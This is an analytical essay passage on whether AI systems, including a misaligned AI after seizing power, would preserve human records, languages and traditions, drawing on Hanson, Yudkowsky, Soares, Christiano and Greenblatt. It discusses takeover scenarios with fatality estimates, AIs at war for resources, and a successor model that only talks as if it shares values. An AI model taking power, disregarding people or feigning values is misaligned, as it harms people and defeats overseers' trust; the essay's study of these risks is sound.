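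Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In past technological upheavals, people organised, fought back and sometimes changed course. Jedlička expects the same with AI, partly because people become attached to what they have and resist giving it up. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but answer that companies profiting from AI would use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion. That influence might make resistance ineffective, but would not necessarily do so.

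Resistance could also save some traditions without stopping the general trend. Jedlička expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds, so human culture might last longest in places that adopted it late or turned against it. These places would still need land, income and legal rights, and they might struggle to keep them if their neighbours' machines were much more productive.

### Norm drift in people and machines

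The economist Robin Hanson relies on a similar theory of competing cultures but thinks the protection it describes has already largely gone. A firm can try a new accounting method on its own, and other firms can copy it if it works, but one couple can't change what their whole society admires or expects of a marriage. Hanson thinks norms like these improve mainly when whole cultures compete and some fail.

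*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay written after an interview with Hanson, quotes his argument that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones, and those largely into one culture shared by the world's elites. He argues that because people are richer, healthier and more peaceful, cultures hardly ever die. Meanwhile the economy changes quickly, and people admire activists who change norms for reasons mostly unrelated to a society's survival. Hanson calls the result "cultural drift", or norm drift, and says its clearest symptom is falling birth rates.

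Hanson expects the population to shrink and innovation nearly to stop, until insular groups with large families, such as the Amish, replace today's dominant culture. A group of 500,000 that doubled every 20 years would number about 500 million after two centuries. But critics in the discussion of *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* point out that such groups could change or split as they grew. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the study of cultural evolution, doubt that a smaller population would stop innovating, because universities and research institutions now do much of the work that once depended on large numbers of people.

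AI could make up for the missing people, but it might not stop cultural drift. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson considers AI and software copies of human brains. Such minds would take their norms from a culture, as people do, and might be just as inclined to change them for no good reason. Easy communication would push them towards one shared culture, although some variety might arise if groups handle the arrival of digital minds differently.

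Hanson expects selection to be much stronger. If owners could copy digital workers faster than the economy grew, wages would fall to the cost of running them. Poverty and war could then end whole cultures of digital minds, as they once ended human ones. A reader replied that people could easily prevent some hardships in a virtual world, especially disease. That may be true, but software with no income would still stop running if nobody paid for its electricity.

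In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson hopes that capitalism will provide this selection, since people who object to markets in marriage or child-rearing might accept them among AIs. For this to work, people could not protect AIs as they protect one another or force AIs to follow human culture. Hanson therefore thinks strict control of AI would prolong norm drift.

One reader answered that the obvious adaptation for AI cultures would be "to cut us out of the loop altogether." The reader added that "adaptive" can describe an idea that spreads well, a way of life that helps people raise children, or an AI that makes money and so gets copied. An AI culture with no ballads could be very adaptive in the last sense. Stronger selection might therefore stop norm drift among machines and speed up the loss of human traditions.

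Hanson wants to save cherished parts of today's culture from successor civilisations that would discard them. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view the loss would be bad, since selection is supposed to replace failing cultures with better-adapted ones. Hanson replied that we value things in our culture, just as some Romans valued things in theirs, and that this is reason enough to protect them. This seems a good answer, but it means people have to protect what they cherish by some means other than selection.

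*Considerations on Cultural Drift* suggests monasteries, the traditional way of carrying learning through a dark age. Hanson also objects to laws that stop foundations from reinvesting their income indefinitely, which suggests another possibility. A foundation with enough capital could pay for an archive long after its founders' culture had gone. But it would depend on courts that still enforced its charter, and on trustees who did more than the charter's wording required. If the courts and trustees were AI systems indifferent to human culture, they might need some reason of their own to keep the archive going.

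### Reasons for an indifferent system to keep records

The most obvious consideration is that storing human culture costs little. At a dollar a month per terabyte, 100,000 terabytes costs $1.2 million a year, which is about 12 billionths of a world economy of about $100 trillion a year. That is enough space for scans of well over 100 million books and a great deal of music and film.

However, an AI might not spare something just because doing so would take few resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose very little by leaving a gap to let that light through. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault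 wouldn't give a stranger $77 just because he could afford it.

An indifferent system might leave an archive alone, but untended digital records decay much faster than parchment. If half of the working drives in an untended archive failed every ten years, only about one in a thousand would still work after a century. Even if maintaining the records takes few resources, the keeper still needs a reason to do it.

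Low cost does protect records from ordinary economic competition. Suppose two AI firms reinvest everything they earn, except that one spends a fixed share on human culture. If the share is 1%, that firm will be half the size of its rival by the time the rival has doubled 100 times. If the share is 12 billionths, it will be less than a millionth smaller. Competition could therefore drive out a firm that set aside farmland and fishing grounds for living communities, but it would barely affect one that only stored files. A war between AI systems would be more dangerous for both kinds of firm, because a rival might seize the data centre or cut off its power.

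#### Evidence about evolved minds

Human records could help an AI understand how intelligent life develops, which might matter if the AI expected to meet other civilisations or wanted to predict what the remaining people would do. A reader discussing *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay by Nate Soares of MIRI, mentions science as one reason to keep humans themselves.

An AI system that does science has reason to preserve human records and keep them intelligible, since it can't learn much from a text without knowing its language and setting. But a sample may be enough. A random sample of 10,000 ballads would show what share end in a death with a margin of error of about one percentage point, and a million would reduce that to about a tenth of a point. If the system stored a random 1% of all ballads, "Hildina" would have a 99% chance of being left out. A researcher interested in unusual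 cases might choose it deliberately because it is one of the few long texts in Norn. But competition could end the research early, because a system fighting for resources has little use for findings that might be useful in a thousand years.

#### Keeping the option open

A keeper can delete the only copy of a text later, but it can't undo the deletion. Storing photographs of the fisherman's notebook for a century costs about 24 cents. If there were a one in 10,000 chance that someone would need them, storing them would be worthwhile if that use were worth more than $2,400.

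This reasoning supports keeping records, and in principle living practices too, since a recording can't fully replace the last fluent speaker of a language. But keeping a language alive takes far more resources than storing a file. The argument also applies to too many things. The arrangement of leaves in a forest is irreplaceable too, and nobody records it, so an AI system must already have some reason to think that songs are more likely to matter. It must also give enough weight to the distant future. If it discounts the future by 5% a year, a benefit a century away counts for less than a hundredth of its value. Competition favors systems that focus on the near term when one that falls behind today may not exist in a century.

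#### Selling to someone who cares

AI systems might also keep human culture because somebody else values it and will pay for it. The buyers could be other AI systems, people who still own property, or aliens. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, though he doesn't count this as the AI sparing anyone.

Yudkowsky warns that trade protects only those who can offer something more cheaply than anyone else. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but many cost more to feed than their work was worth. Old songs are harder to replace than horses' labour, because nobody can work out the words of a lost ballad from scratch. But anyone who has the words can copy them for almost nothing, so the price would fall quickly once several sellers had them. A seller who wanted to keep the price up might hide its copy or even destroy the others.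 Trade could therefore preserve a record but make it harder to find, and easier to lose if only one copy remained.

Some writers extend the idea to parties that can never communicate. An AI might treat weak creatures well because it hopes that distant civilisations reason in the same way, or because it suspects that it is in a simulation whose makers reward kindness. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks such arguments matter when the AI would have to give up very little. Soares says that the idea about distant civilisations has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has tried to examine it. Even if these arguments work, it is hard to see why they would lead an AI to preserve a song from Foula rather than provide something else that a distant stranger might want.

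### Would a slight concern for people be enough?

A system that cared even slightly about people might do more to preserve culture than one with all of these practical reasons. Researchers have debated whether AI systems are likely to care this much, mostly while discussing whether a misaligned AI (one whose aims conflict with its developers' intentions) would let people live after taking power.

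Soares argues that a completely indifferent AI would kill everyone, because living things contain energy it could use, Earth would freeze if it captured all the sunlight, and people might build a rival AI. He also thinks that getting an AI to care a little is almost as hard as aligning it completely. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some horses survived the car because people loved them. They expect people to fare worse, since an advanced AI would find better uses for the matter and energy that people need and probably wouldn't love them.

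Christiano replied that sparing people would use only between a billionth and a trillionth of an AI's resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people readily spend more than that on protecting animals they will never see or honouring gods they don't believe in. Christiano thinks preferences form messily, so it would be surprising if an AI trained among people were completely indifferent to them. He puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%.

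Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. Greenblatt guesses there is an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to spare people, and a 20% chance that something would override a small motive. Together, these give about a 70% chance that such a motive exists and is enough. After allowing for stronger motives and other causes of death, Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die in a takeover and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. Greenblatt describes these figures as rough guesses.

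A commenter objected that valuing something slightly doesn't usually lead people to spend a little on it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. And a billionth of the reachable universe could still be a galaxy.

The disagreement is partly about the form of an AI's preferences. Let R be the resources it can reach and c the share it would lose by sparing Earth. If it values every unit of resources equally, it spares Earth only when Earth is worth more to it than c × R, a threshold that rises as it reaches more of the universe. If its satisfaction grows with the logarithm of R, sparing Earth lowers that satisfaction by −ln(1 − c). This is roughly c, however large R is, so a concern of a few billionths could be enough. Greenblatt replied that his argument doesn't assume such diminishing returns. He uses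 "slight concern" to mean a willingness to give up about a billionth of all resources. That makes his reasoning consistent but leaves open how likely an AI is to have that much concern.

Competition is the main threat here too. Christiano thinks conflict between AI systems is the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover. A delay of a few days would hardly affect what AI systems could achieve together, but it might decide which of them won a war. Greenblatt also says that one way a small motive could fail is an industrial race between AIs that can't coordinate.

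#### What people would need to keep their traditions

Human survival alone might preserve little culture. Greenblatt notes that an AI could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or keep them only as software. The fishermen's descendants could still recite the rule about giving away a tenth of the catch, but they would have no catch to share. Leaving Earth habitable would use more of an AI's resources than a shelter would, though Greenblatt estimates that it would still probably use less than a billionth of them.

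The number of survivors also matters. *An appeal to AI superintelligence* argues that some of the usual reasons for sparing humanity would justify keeping only some people. If an AI picked a million people at random from eight billion, a language with 10,000 speakers would have an average of 1.25 left. Most languages that small would have one speaker or none, so nobody could hold a conversation in them, even if every survivor lived comfortably.

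What an AI kept would also depend on what it cared about. Christiano has in mind an AI that gives some weight to what existing weak creatures want. Such an AI would have a reason to let people go on singing, worshipping and arguing as they chose, even if it didn't like their songs. That would support living practice and let traditions influence what their communities did next. An excerpt from *Niceness is unnatural* makes a similar point, that an AI might cooperate with people without sharing their tastes in art or humour.

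Soares fears instead that an AI with a slight interest in something like humans would build a version of them it preferred. People who set out to protect nature might similarly want to redesign it so that animals no longer suffered. An AI that cared about ballads in this way could replace them with improved ones, which might be good songs but not the ones people had handed down.

Kindness to individuals doesn't guarantee that their way of life will continue, either. A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don’t come free*, another essay by Soares, wishes chickens well and hates factory farming but wouldn't mind a future with no chickens. An AI could take the same attitude toward Faroese. It might treat every speaker generously, help each child learn a more widely spoken language, and let Faroese die out without making anyone unhappy.

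### Can developers train AI to value culture?

Developers could try to give AI systems a concern for culture while they still depend on people. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's Claude models should behave and why, asks Claude to be "a genuinely good, wise, and virtuous agent". It also asks Claude to help people on their own terms, be wary of flattening the world's diversity, and respect what it inherits and cannot replace.

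These instructions are mostly about restraint. An AI could follow them by leaving a small tradition alone, and still let its last recordings decay. Restraint may also conflict with the hope, stated in the document, that Claude will sometimes see further than people do in ethics. If a future model concluded that a religious community's norms were mistaken, it would have to decide how much weight to give its own judgement. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) also points out that particular groups write such documents, so a model may absorb their cultural perspective along with the instruction to respect others.

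Writing down a value is also easier than getting a model to hold it in unfamiliar situations. The constitution gives safety priority partly because Anthropic worries that its attempts to give Claude good values will fail. An AI that no longer needs people and could use their archive's electricity for something else would be in a situation very different from anything in present training. A model that speaks warmly about endangered languages might not devote any resources to preserving them in that situation.

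Developers might find exemplary stories and arguments about right and wrong useful for teaching values to AI, which would give them a practical reason to keep some moral heritage. But this would favour whatever taught well, as happened with the schoolbooks that scribes copied.

Developers would also have to decide what kind of concern to aim for. An AI that valued traditions for their own sake might preserve them too rigidly, for instance by discouraging a village from changing a song. Sahoo similarly warns that officials who ask what a community's values are may freeze something its members are still arguing about. It seems safer to aim for an AI that cares whether people can continue, change or give up their traditions as they choose, and that keeps records of what they give up. This concern covers all four degrees of preservation but allows a living practice to end if its practitioners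 want it to.

Even an AI that cared about culture in this way would have to compete with others that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions won't be enough, because a company or country that protects human interests may lose ground to one that doesn't. Agreements that make all competitors bear the same costs could help if they can check that the others are complying.

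The concern would also have to pass from each model to its replacement. If each new model had a 98% chance of inheriting it, the concern would have only a 13% chance of lasting through 100 replacements. An AI that had the concern might improve those odds by checking whether its successors shared it. A reader of Hanson's essay on digital minds makes a similar point, that an AI with goals would hesitate to build a better version of itself if it couldn't be sure the new one would share them. But the AI would have to distinguish a successor that cares about old songs from one that has only learned to talk as if it does.
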